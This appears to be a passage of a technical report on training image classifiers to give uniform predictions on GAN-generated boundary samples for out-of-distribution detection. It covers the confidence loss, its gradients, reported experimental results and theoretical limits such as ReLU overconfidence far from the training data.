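# Training classifiers to be unsure on GAN-generated boundary samples

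## Overconfident classifiers and the idea of generating outliers

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a classifier's training data. A neural network with a fixed list of image classes assigns every image to one of them, even images that belong to none, and often with high confidence. One group of methods addresses this during training by using a second network to generate artificial inputs near the edge of the training data and teaching the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes on these inputs. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach for image classifiers, with a generative adversarial network (GAN) as the second network.

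An in-distribution input comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. For a network that reads handwritten digits, a photograph of a kitchen is OOD. The classifier should flag such an input or decline to label it.

### Why strange inputs get confident answers

The last layer of a classifier with K classes computes K real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

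$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities always sum to 1, and there is no output for "none of the above", so the known classes share all of the probability on any input. The most uncertain prediction possible is an even split, with 1/K for each class, which requires all K logits to be equal. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, over the training examples only. The loss does not constrain the logits on any other input, so training does not push them to be equal on unfamiliar inputs.

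The exponential in the softmax makes matters worse because it turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. If nine of ten classes have a logit of 0 and the tenth has a logit of 3, the tenth class gets a probability of 69%. Raising its logit to 5 raises that probability to 94%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), its average confidence was 91%.

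Developers usually test a classifier on data from the same distribution as the training set, which hides the problem. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-set assumption and note that any type of input can appear in practice.

### From a score to a decision

The simplest detector compares the largest of the classifier's $K$ probabilities, called the maximum softmax score $q(x) = \max_k p_k$, with a threshold $\delta$. If $q(x) \ge \delta$, the system accepts the input and gives the predicted label. Otherwise it abstains, and can hand the case to a person. This works even if the scores are not calibrated probabilities, as long as they are higher on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones.

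Plain accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector, since a detector that accepts everything looks excellent when outliers are rare. Researchers mostly use these measures instead:

- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. A value of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. It requires no choice of threshold.
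- **FPR95** is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of in-distribution inputs.
- **TNR95** is the share of OOD inputs that it rejects at that same threshold, so FPR95 and TNR95 sum to 100%.

Suppose a test has twenty in-distribution images and five OOD images. Eighteen of the twenty score above 0.90, one scores 0.60 and one scores 0.40. The OOD images score 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. To accept 95% of the in-distribution images, or nineteen of them, the detector needs a threshold of 0.60. It then also accepts three of the five OOD images, so FPR95 is 60% and TNR95 is 40%. The AUROC is the share of the 100 possible pairs in which the in-distribution image scores higher than the OOD image. This is true of all 90 pairs involving the eighteen highest-scoring images, two involving the image at 0.60 and one involving the image at 0.40, so the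 AUROC is 93%. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still accept most of the outliers at a threshold that someone might use.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the maximum softmax score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than its inflated values suggest. Their digit classifier was 91% confident on noise but usually even more confident on real digits, which gave an AUROC of 90%. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached 95% against photographs of scenes. Results were weaker when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* reached only 61% against text from weblogs.

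Faults in the classifier also carry over to the detector. Lee and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. When they used its maximum softmax score to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from a different collection of scene photographs, the AUROC was 40.7%, worse than guessing. The networks and the outliers both differ from those of Hendrycks and Gimpel, so the gap between the results has no single explanation. It still shows why Lee and colleagues changed how the classifier learns rather than changing the detector.

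### Calibration is a separate property

The title of their paper joins two things that are best kept apart: calibrated confidence and OOD detection. The standard account of calibration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure the failure, one sorts n predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin. The expected calibration error is the weighted average gap:

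$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues found that a five-layer network of an older design came close to this ideal on CIFAR-100 (the 100-class relative of CIFAR-10), while a modern 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data, which changes the confidence but not the predicted label.

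All of this assumes that training and test data share a distribution, as Guo and colleagues state. If an input belongs to no known class, every label is wrong, so the only calibrated confidence would be zero, but the maximum softmax score over K classes is always at least 1/K. Calibration on familiar inputs therefore doesn't limit confidence on other inputs, and a classifier could have an ECE of zero on its test set and still assign 99% confidence to noise.

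The reverse holds too, because AUROC, FPR95 and TNR95 depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every score and the threshold in the example above leaves all three unchanged, but the scores lose any meaning as probabilities. Lee and colleagues measured the two properties separately, using detection metrics for OOD inputs and ECE only for in-distribution test images.

In a middle case, inputs differ from the training data but still belong to a known class, as a blurred photograph of a dog does. These inputs have a correct label, so calibration is still well defined. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier large comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse under distribution shift.

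### Where the outliers should come from

If ordinary training doesn't constrain a classifier's output on unfamiliar inputs, the natural remedy is to add such inputs to the training data and penalise the classifier for being confident about them. But for a classifier of handwritten digits, unfamiliar inputs include nearly every possible image, and nobody knows in advance which of them a deployed system will receive. Lee and colleagues give both reasons for not relying on a collection of real outliers, and Salehi and colleagues likewise attribute the difficulty of OOD detection to the impossibility of modelling every unknown distribution.

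A generator might supply outliers, and developers could direct it towards those most useful for training the classifier. Lee and colleagues expected these to lie at the edge of the data, the low-density region around the training distribution. A generated input meant to lie there is a boundary sample. The edge of the data is different from a class boundary, the surface where two or more known classes tie for the classifier's highest score. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 can sit on a class boundary and still be ordinary handwriting.

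### What a GAN is built to do

GANs come from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G takes random noise z and turns it into an artificial input G(z). The discriminator D takes an input and outputs the probability that it is real training data. The two play a game over a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

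The first term is high when D gives real inputs a probability near 1, and the second is high when D gives generated inputs a probability near 0. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it. G affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing inputs that D rates as likely to be real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In practice the two updates alternate, and their experiments used one step of each.

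A short calculation shows where the game leads. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of generated inputs. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Substituting this into the objective leaves the generator to minimise $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. So the generator is optimal only when it reproduces the training distribution exactly, at which point the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual convergence guarantees fail for real networks because the problem is nonconvex in the generator's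 parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's.

A perfect GAN is unsuitable for generating outliers because its samples would match the training data. With handwritten digits, for example, it would generate new sevens as "outliers", and training would push the classifier to be both confident and unsure about sevens. Lee and colleagues therefore gave the generator a second objective, to produce samples on which the classifier's probabilities are close to uniform, and trained the generator and classifier together.

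### Two precursors

The idea that a generator can help by producing samples outside the data distribution came from semi-supervised learning, where a classifier has few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In the GAN version, the discriminator is also the classifier, with K outputs for the real classes and one reject class for generated inputs. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN* that a perfect generator does not help this classifier. If real and generated inputs follow the same distribution, the optimal discriminator assigns probability one half to the reject class for every input. Then for any classifier that fits the labelled examples, however badly it generalises, there is a discriminator that makes the same predictions among the real classes and is optimal for the whole objective.

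In their analysis, the helpful generator is a "bad" one, whose samples fill the gaps between the classes in the network's internal feature space. Training lowers the scores of the real classes wherever generated samples lie, so the class boundaries run through regions with little real data.

To build such a generator, Dai and colleagues combined three terms. The first keeps the average features of generated inputs close to those of real data. The second rewards variety to prevent mode collapse, in which a generator produces only part of the variety it should. The third penalises samples that fall where real data are dense. A GAN produces samples but not densities, so the third term needed a separate density model, PixelCNN++, which they trained beforehand and froze.

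The density term helped less than the theory might suggest. On MNIST, with 100 labelled digits, it cut the average number of test errors from 85.0 to 79.5, although the reported spread was about ten errors either way. On photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), it lowered the error rate from 4.25% to 4.19%. Dai and colleagues did not train a density model for CIFAR-10 because they were short of computing resources and expected no benefit when the generated images were already so unrealistic. The variety term helped more on the harder data, cutting the SVHN error rate from 6.83% to 4.63%.

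A later analysis, *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?* (2020), objects that no generator can reasonably be expected to fill the whole complement of the data. Its own argument needs only some generated point suitably placed between two real ones. Lee and colleagues made the more practical objection that a density model may be unavailable or take a lot of compute to train, so they used the classifier itself as a substitute.

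*Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) addresses open-set recognition, a problem closer to OOD detection. The system must classify inputs from known classes and detect inputs from classes absent in training. An existing method, OpenMax, measures how far an input's internal activations lie from the average for each known class and uses those distances to infer a probability for "unknown". Ge and colleagues wanted images of unknown classes to train on.

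One way to generate outliers starts with a conditional GAN, whose generator receives a code for the desired class along with noise. After training the GAN on the known classes, researchers fed it mixtures of class codes, which produced images partway between, say, a 3 and a 5. They ran each image through a classifier trained on the known classes. If the classifier's label differed from the class with the largest weight in the mixture, they kept the image as an example of the reject class. A generator trained only on the digits 2 to 7 sometimes produced shapes resembling 8 and 9.

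The synthetic images improved open-set recognition on MNIST, with six known digits and four held out, and on a set of handwritten symbols with 60 known and 35 unknown classes. At the best threshold, accuracy on unknown classes was nearly ten percentage points higher than with OpenMax. Even an ordinary softmax classifier with the extra class was competitive with OpenMax on MNIST, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the images themselves.

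On ImageNet, a large collection of natural photographs, Ge and colleagues saw no obvious improvement. The generated mixtures were unrealistic blends or looked like a single class. They argue that digits share strokes and curves that a generator can recombine, whereas ImageNet classes have so little in common that mixing their codes does little more than average pixels. The method also assumes that unknown classes resemble the known ones, and Ge and colleagues explicitly exclude test inputs from other datasets. It therefore gives a digit classifier some preparation for unfamiliar digits, but none for unrelated images such as a photograph of a kitchen.

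## The loss that asks for uniform predictions on outliers

Lee and colleagues changed how the classifier learns by adding one term to its training loss. They call the result the confidence loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_{\text{in}}}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] + \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{out}}}\bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(U \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

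The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled training data, where θ stands for the network's weights. The second term is an average over outliers, which come from another distribution $P_{\text{out}}$. For each outlier, it measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's prediction and U, the uniform distribution that gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The KL divergence, $\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_k q_k \log(q_k/p_k)$, is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The outliers need no labels because they all have the same target, U.

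The penalty weight β scales the second term. Both terms are averages, so at β = 1 a typical outlier carries as much weight as a typical training example, however many of each there are. At β = 0 the loss reduces to the ordinary training loss, and the detector does not change.

### How the penalty acts on the logits

Training adjusts the network by following the gradient of the loss, which passes through the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ first. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the penalty on one outlier is

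$$\text{KL}(U \,\|\, P) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k - \log K$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$, and that of the second is $-1/K$. So

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{KL}(U \,\|\, P)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \frac{1}{K}$$

Gradient descent lowers the logit of every class whose probability is above 1/K and raises the logit of every class whose probability is below it, in proportion to the difference from 1/K. Ordinary cross-entropy has a gradient of the same form, with the correct label in place of the uniform target.

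The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the reverse form, KL(P‖U), would also be zero only at a uniform prediction. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) works it out as $\log K - H(P)$, where $H(P) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ is the entropy of the prediction. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, applied this form to ordinary training examples to reduce overfitting. From their formula for the gradient of the entropy, it follows that

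$$\frac{\partial\, \text{KL}(P \,\|\, U)}{\partial z_i} = p_i\bigl(\log p_i + H(P)\bigr)$$

Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an outlier a top probability of 0.99, and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.01 equally. The forward divergence, KL(U‖P), is then about 3.82 and the reverse about 2.22. The gradients on the top logit differ much more, at 0.89 and 0.07. The same calculation for other top probabilities gives:

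| Top probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Forward gradient on top logit | Reverse gradient on top logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 3.82 | 2.22 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 0.9999 | 7.96 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.001 |

As the top probability p approaches 1, the forward divergence grows without limit because it includes the logarithms of the other nine probabilities, which approach zero, each with weight 1/10. The reverse divergence weights those logarithms by the probabilities themselves, so it levels off at log 10, or about 2.30. When the other classes share the remainder equally, the gradient of the reverse divergence on the top logit is $p(1-p)\log\frac{9p}{1-p}$. This approaches zero as p approaches 1, so the reverse form corrects the most confident mistakes only weakly. Its gradient is larger than the forward form's only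 at moderate confidence, below about 0.73 in this example, and the two forms behave almost identically near the uniform prediction.

Suppose gradient descent acts directly on the ten logits with a step size of 1, and the top probability starts at 0.99. The forward form brings that probability below one half in six steps, while the reverse form takes nineteen. These counts do not carry over to a real network, because it updates shared weights and Lee and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's updates. The size of the gradient still matters, because the penalty competes with the cross-entropy from training images in every update.

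Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, say they train a classifier with the forward form because its gradient is stronger. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) replaces the KL divergence with the sum of absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and 1/K, and reports that this worked best when combined with a second term that ties confidence on training data to accuracy. In the example above, that sum has a gradient of only 0.02 on the top logit. A large gradient on confident outliers is an advantage of the forward KL, but evidently not every method of this kind needs one.

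### When the outliers resemble the training data

The confidence loss relies on outliers being different from training inputs. A generator may violate this assumption, since a perfect GAN reproduces the training distribution. Lee and colleagues do not work out the loss's effect in that case, so the following derivation is this report's own.

Suppose $P_{\text{out}}$ equals $P_{\text{in}}$. Both averages then run over the same inputs, and an input with correct label y contributes

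$$-\log p_y + \beta\,\text{KL}(U \,\|\, P) = -(1+\beta)\sum_k t_k \log p_k - \beta \log K, \qquad t = \frac{e_y + \beta U}{1+\beta}$$

Here $e_y$ is the one-hot target, with probability 1 on the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, the expression is the cross-entropy against the softened target t. This is label smoothing, a common training technique that mixes each one-hot target with the uniform distribution. With ten classes, the target for the correct label is

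$$t_y = \frac{1 + \beta/10}{1+\beta}$$

which gives about 0.92 at β = 0.1 and 0.55 at β = 1. At β = 2, the largest weight that Lee and colleagues tried, it falls to 0.40.

The correct label keeps the highest target at every β, so accuracy need not suffer. Pereyra and colleagues found small benefits from label smoothing. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered the test error of a network with dropout from 7.04% to 6.89%. They measured smoothing by the share of the target from the uniform distribution, which here equals β/(1+β). The best share in their image experiments was 0.1, close to the 0.09 given by β = 0.1. A β of 1 gives a share of 0.5, the largest they tried on images.

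However, smoothing has the wrong effect for detection, because it lowers the target on familiar inputs without setting one on unfamiliar inputs. A partial overlap between the outliers and the training distribution has the same effect on a smaller scale. If a fifth of the outliers follow the training distribution and the others lie elsewhere, the target for the correct label at β = 1 is 0.85.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a general result that contains label smoothing as a special case. For any outlier distribution, the prediction that minimises the expected confidence loss is

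$$p^*(y \mid x) = w(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - w(x)}{K}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{in}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x) + \beta P_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The weight w(x) is the probability that x is in-distribution when outliers are β times as common as training inputs. It is 1 where only training data occur and 0 where only outliers occur. Where neither occurs, w(x) is undefined and the loss sets no target, so the classifier's output depends on how the network extrapolates.

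Under this formula, the maximum softmax score also mixes doubt about an input's class with doubt about whether it is an outlier. An ordinary handwritten digit that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 has a w of 1 and a maximum score of 0.5. An input that clearly looks like a 7 but is as likely to be an outlier as a training example scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55. Any threshold that rejects the possible outlier therefore also rejects the ordinary digit. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that this score ranks inputs differently from w(x), which would be the optimal score if the test outliers had the same distribution as the training outliers. In their experiments this made little difference. Across five combinations of datasets, the average FPR95 was 19.5% with the confidence loss and 18.9% with a detector trained to estimate w(x) directly, compared with 60.8% with ordinary training.

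Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that a uniform target erases information about which classes an outlier resembles, and that this limits how well a classifier can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. An outlier such as a school bus, for example, resembles a truck more than a cat. They instead divide the logits on each outlier by a learned temperature and use the resulting prediction, which is flatter but not uniform, as the target. With CIFAR-100 as training data, this lowered FPR95 from 54.8% to 46.1% on unrelated test images such as house numbers and textures, but only from 30.7% to 30.1% on test images more similar to CIFAR-100. Information about resemblance would presumably help most with the similar images, so the improvement may have another cause. The experiment still suggests that the target doesn't need to be exactly uniform.

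### Tests with real outlier datasets

Before they added a generator, Lee and colleagues tested the confidence loss with existing image collections as outliers. Their main experiment used VGGNet, a convolutional network, with 13 layers. They trained two classifiers to read the house numbers in SVHN, one with a penalty on CIFAR-10 photographs and one without. They trained two more to classify CIFAR-10, one with a penalty on SVHN images and one without. They then tested all four on outliers not used in the penalty, which were scene photographs from LSUN, varied objects from TinyImageNet, and Gaussian noise.

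The table gives TNR95, first for ordinary training and then for the confidence loss. A detector that guesses at random scores 5%.

| Test outliers | SVHN classifier, CIFAR-10 as training outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier, SVHN as training outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the training outliers | 47.4% → 99.9% | 13.7% → 99.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 49.0% → 100.0% | 13.6% → 9.9% |
| LSUN | 46.3% → 100.0% | 14.0% → 10.5% |
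| Gaussian noise | 56.1% → 100.0% | 2.8% → 3.3% |

With the confidence loss, the SVHN classifier rejected nearly all outliers, even those of the three kinds absent from training. The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject house numbers just as reliably, but it became slightly worse at rejecting scenes and objects. Its TNR95 on LSUN fell from 14.0% to 10.5%, so the detector accepted nearly nine in ten scene photographs.

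With the penalty, classification accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2% on SVHN and from 80.1% to 80.6% on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues had thought accuracy might fall, and they attribute the fact that it didn't to the flexibility of deep networks. Detection results followed the same pattern with AlexNet, an older and shallower architecture. TNR95 on LSUN rose from 44.6% to 100% for the SVHN classifier and fell from 10.7% to 8.1% for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

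Lee and colleagues chose β from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, tuning it with 1,000 images from each outlier dataset. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, decline to compare their results directly with those of Lee and colleagues because a developer would not have samples of future outliers. This tuning could make the successes look better than they are, but it cannot explain the failure on CIFAR-10.

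### Why the CIFAR-10 classifier failed

Lee and colleagues suggest that the SVHN images did not cover the range of outliers in the test. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) describes the same problem more generally, as a difference in distribution between the training outliers and those a system receives later.

This also accounts for the difference between the two classifiers. CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and LSUN are all photographs of objects or places, so an SVHN classifier that learns to be unsure about CIFAR-10 has already learned most of what it needs for the other two. The CIFAR-10 classifier's training outliers were all close-ups of digits, so it can satisfy the penalty by recognising digits and giving a uniform prediction for them. This rule doesn't help with a photograph of a bedroom, which looks more like the CIFAR-10 training images than like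 a house number.

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a stronger network, which classified about 95% of test images correctly. With SVHN as the training outliers, the detector accepted only 0.03% of SVHN test images. On LSUN, FPR95 was 54.3%, compared with 52.7% after ordinary training. On artificial images, FPR95 fell from 62.6% to 41.3% for smooth noise but rose from 75.7% to 92.0% for uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute these results to SVHN being easy to tell from CIFAR-10, which lets the network overfit to that one outlier set. Lee and colleagues' weaker classifier therefore does not fully explain their result.

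The same loss works much better with other outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues also evaluated a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web images, and its FPR95 on LSUN was 2.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained it for their work on Outlier Exposure, which combines the confidence loss with a large and varied set of real outliers. They set β to 0.5 for all image experiments and did not tune it on the test outliers. Outlier Exposure raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC across their test sets from 89.3% to 97.8%. When they instead made outliers by adding noise to images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

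Lee and colleagues saw a similar difference with a small network trained on SVHN, where outliers from TinyImageNet or LSUN improved detection more than synthetic ones. They took this to suggest that outliers close to the training data are more effective, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of closeness, because the photographs are also more varied than noise.

A varied set of outliers does not help equally with every training set. Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages, another large collection of photographs, as the source of outliers and reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on LSUN from 50% to zero. On CIFAR-100, which has different classes of a similar kind, FPR95 fell only from 60.4% to 54.1%. Tiny Images lowered it to 26.1%, an advantage that Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute partly to CIFAR-10 having been drawn from that collection. The creators of Tiny Images have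 since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images. Few developers can count on having outliers so closely related to their training data.

Lee and colleagues learned from the failure with SVHN that a classifier can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly without improving on other inputs. Outliers close to the training data looked more promising because the classifier would not be able to identify them from crude cues alone, such as the presence of a digit. Lee and colleagues first tested the idea on points in a two-dimensional box, where they could plot the classifier's confidence everywhere. They then trained a GAN together with the classifier to generate such outliers for images.

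## Does low confidence spread to distant inputs?

No finite set of outliers can cover every unfamiliar input, so training on boundary samples is only worthwhile if it also lowers confidence on other unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues assume that a classifier that learns to be unsure all around the edge of the data will stay unsure everywhere beyond it. The confidence loss sets no target for inputs beyond the edge, so the classifier's confidence on them depends on how the network extrapolates.

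### Outliers in a two-dimensional box

Lee and colleagues support the assumption with an experiment on points in a plane. The two classes are Gaussian clouds, and the possible inputs fill a square from −50 to 50 in both directions. They train a network with two hidden layers, using the confidence loss with 100 outliers. The outliers come from the whole square in one version and from a smaller square around the data, from −20 to 20, in the other.

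With outliers from the whole large square, the classifier remained overconfident near the training data. With outliers from the smaller square, it was confident on the training data and unsure everywhere else, including the 84% of the large square that lay outside the smaller one and contained no outliers.

The smaller square has 16% of the area, so only about 16 of the 100 widely scattered outliers would fall inside it. Lee and colleagues expect that adding more scattered outliers would produce the same result as the nearby ones. The advantage of nearby outliers is that fewer are needed, which matters more in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, a cube with 40% of the side length of a larger cube has only about one ten-thousandth of its volume, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Outliers drawn evenly from such a space would almost never land near the data.

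### Why ReLU networks become confident far away

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem that conflicts with the assumption that low confidence spreads to distant inputs. The theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the kind Lee and colleagues used. A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

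For a given input, some of these units are active and the others output zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network is an affine function, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and the network is affine within each. This also holds for networks with convolutions, residual connections and max pooling.

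Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region, the logit of class k is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where the vector $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ belong to the region. Each logit changes at a constant rate along the ray. If class k* has the highest rate, its probability is

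$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\alpha \langle v_{k^*} - v_l,\, x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, so the probability tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same vector v in such a region. Two classes can then tie for the highest rate only along a set of directions with zero volume.

Suppose a two-class classifier has a logit gap of 0.1 times the input's distance from the origin. Its confidence is about 73% at a distance of 10, 99.3% at 50 and above 99.99% at 100. Training on outliers at the edge of the data, at a distance of 10, might lower the gap to zero there without changing its slope. The gap would then be 0.1 times the distance beyond 10, so the classifier would be completely unsure at 10 but 98% confident at 50.

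Confidence stays low at every distance only if the leading logits have exactly the same slope. Enough outliers in an outer region could in principle ensure this by fixing the gap between those logits at zero throughout the region, because an affine function on a plane is zero everywhere if it is zero at three points that do not lie on a line. But training only brings the gap close to zero. If a slope of 0.001 remains, confidence is 51% at a distance of 50, which would look like 50% on a plot of the box, but above 99.99% at a distance of 10,000. Lee and colleagues' plot is therefore compatible with the theorem.

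Hein and colleagues say it is completely open how training could enforce equal slopes. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing all logits by a constant makes the slopes smaller but leaves them unequal.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the theorem to the confidence loss and tested it in the same box. Their classes were Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). Any point more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as an outlier. They trained a network like that of Lee and colleagues on outliers close to the clouds, then tested it on outliers from the whole box. It was highly confident on many of the distant ones. Changing the number of hidden units or the input dimension gave similar results. With sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded,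 the network was confident on fewer outliers, but this did not solve the problem.

The two experiments gave opposite results with nearly the same network, perhaps because the outliers were in different places. Lee and colleagues scattered theirs throughout a square, while Vernekar and colleagues kept theirs close to the clouds. Outliers that extend some way outwards constrain the slopes of the logits more than a thin shell does. When Vernekar and colleagues trained on outliers from the whole box, the confidence loss worked well. Low confidence can therefore spread some distance under favourable conditions, but samples confined to the boundary may not be enough.

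### From the plane to images

The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values are bounded, so an input cannot move outwards forever. If each value lies between 0 and 1, every CIFAR-10 image is within about 55 units of a black one. Vernekar and colleagues argue that confident regions can still occur within the bounds if one logit is sufficiently larger than the others, as it was in their box.

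Hein and colleagues tested the proof's construction on ordinary classifiers by multiplying random noise images by a growing constant until confidence reached 99.9%. The median constant was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs were not valid images, so the researchers moved them back into the permitted range. Confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of the resulting valid images on each of four datasets.

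They also trained classifiers to be unsure on noise, which tests whether low confidence spreads from distant outliers rather than from the edge of the data. One version penalised confidence on smoothed noise images. The other, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), changed each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 to find the input on which the classifier was most confident, and penalised confidence there. The table gives the average maximum softmax score of CIFAR-10 classifiers.

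| Test images | Ordinary training | Penalty on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Most confident input found near noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| LSUN classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

With the plain penalty, the classifier reached the lowest possible confidence on noise, but a search near noise images still found predictions with 98.5% confidence. Low confidence spread to house numbers, which the classifier never saw in training, but not to photographs of classrooms or to CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training data. Distance from the training data alone therefore doesn't predict where low confidence will spread.

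Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, tested the GAN version of Lee and colleagues' method. They measured how well the classifier's confidence separated test images from uniform noise. They then searched a region around each of 200 noise images for the input with the highest confidence. They counted a search as successful if that confidence was higher than the classifier's median confidence on test images.

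| Training data | AUROC, uniform noise | AUROC, most confident input near noise | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 54.4% | 43.5% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 93.2% | 39.5% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.0% | 25.3% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 15.3% | 89.5% |

On SVHN, confidence stayed low throughout the searched regions. On CIFAR-100, the detector separated noise from test images perfectly, but nearly nine in ten searches found an input close to the noise on which the classifier was more confident than on a typical test image. Meinke and Hein chose the regions so that their own classifier had guaranteed low confidence there, which makes the test unsuitable for ranking the methods. The results are still strong evidence that a classifier can do well on random noise and yet be confident on inputs nearby. A system that receives only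 natural images may never encounter such inputs, but an attacker could search for them.

### A uniform target or a reject class

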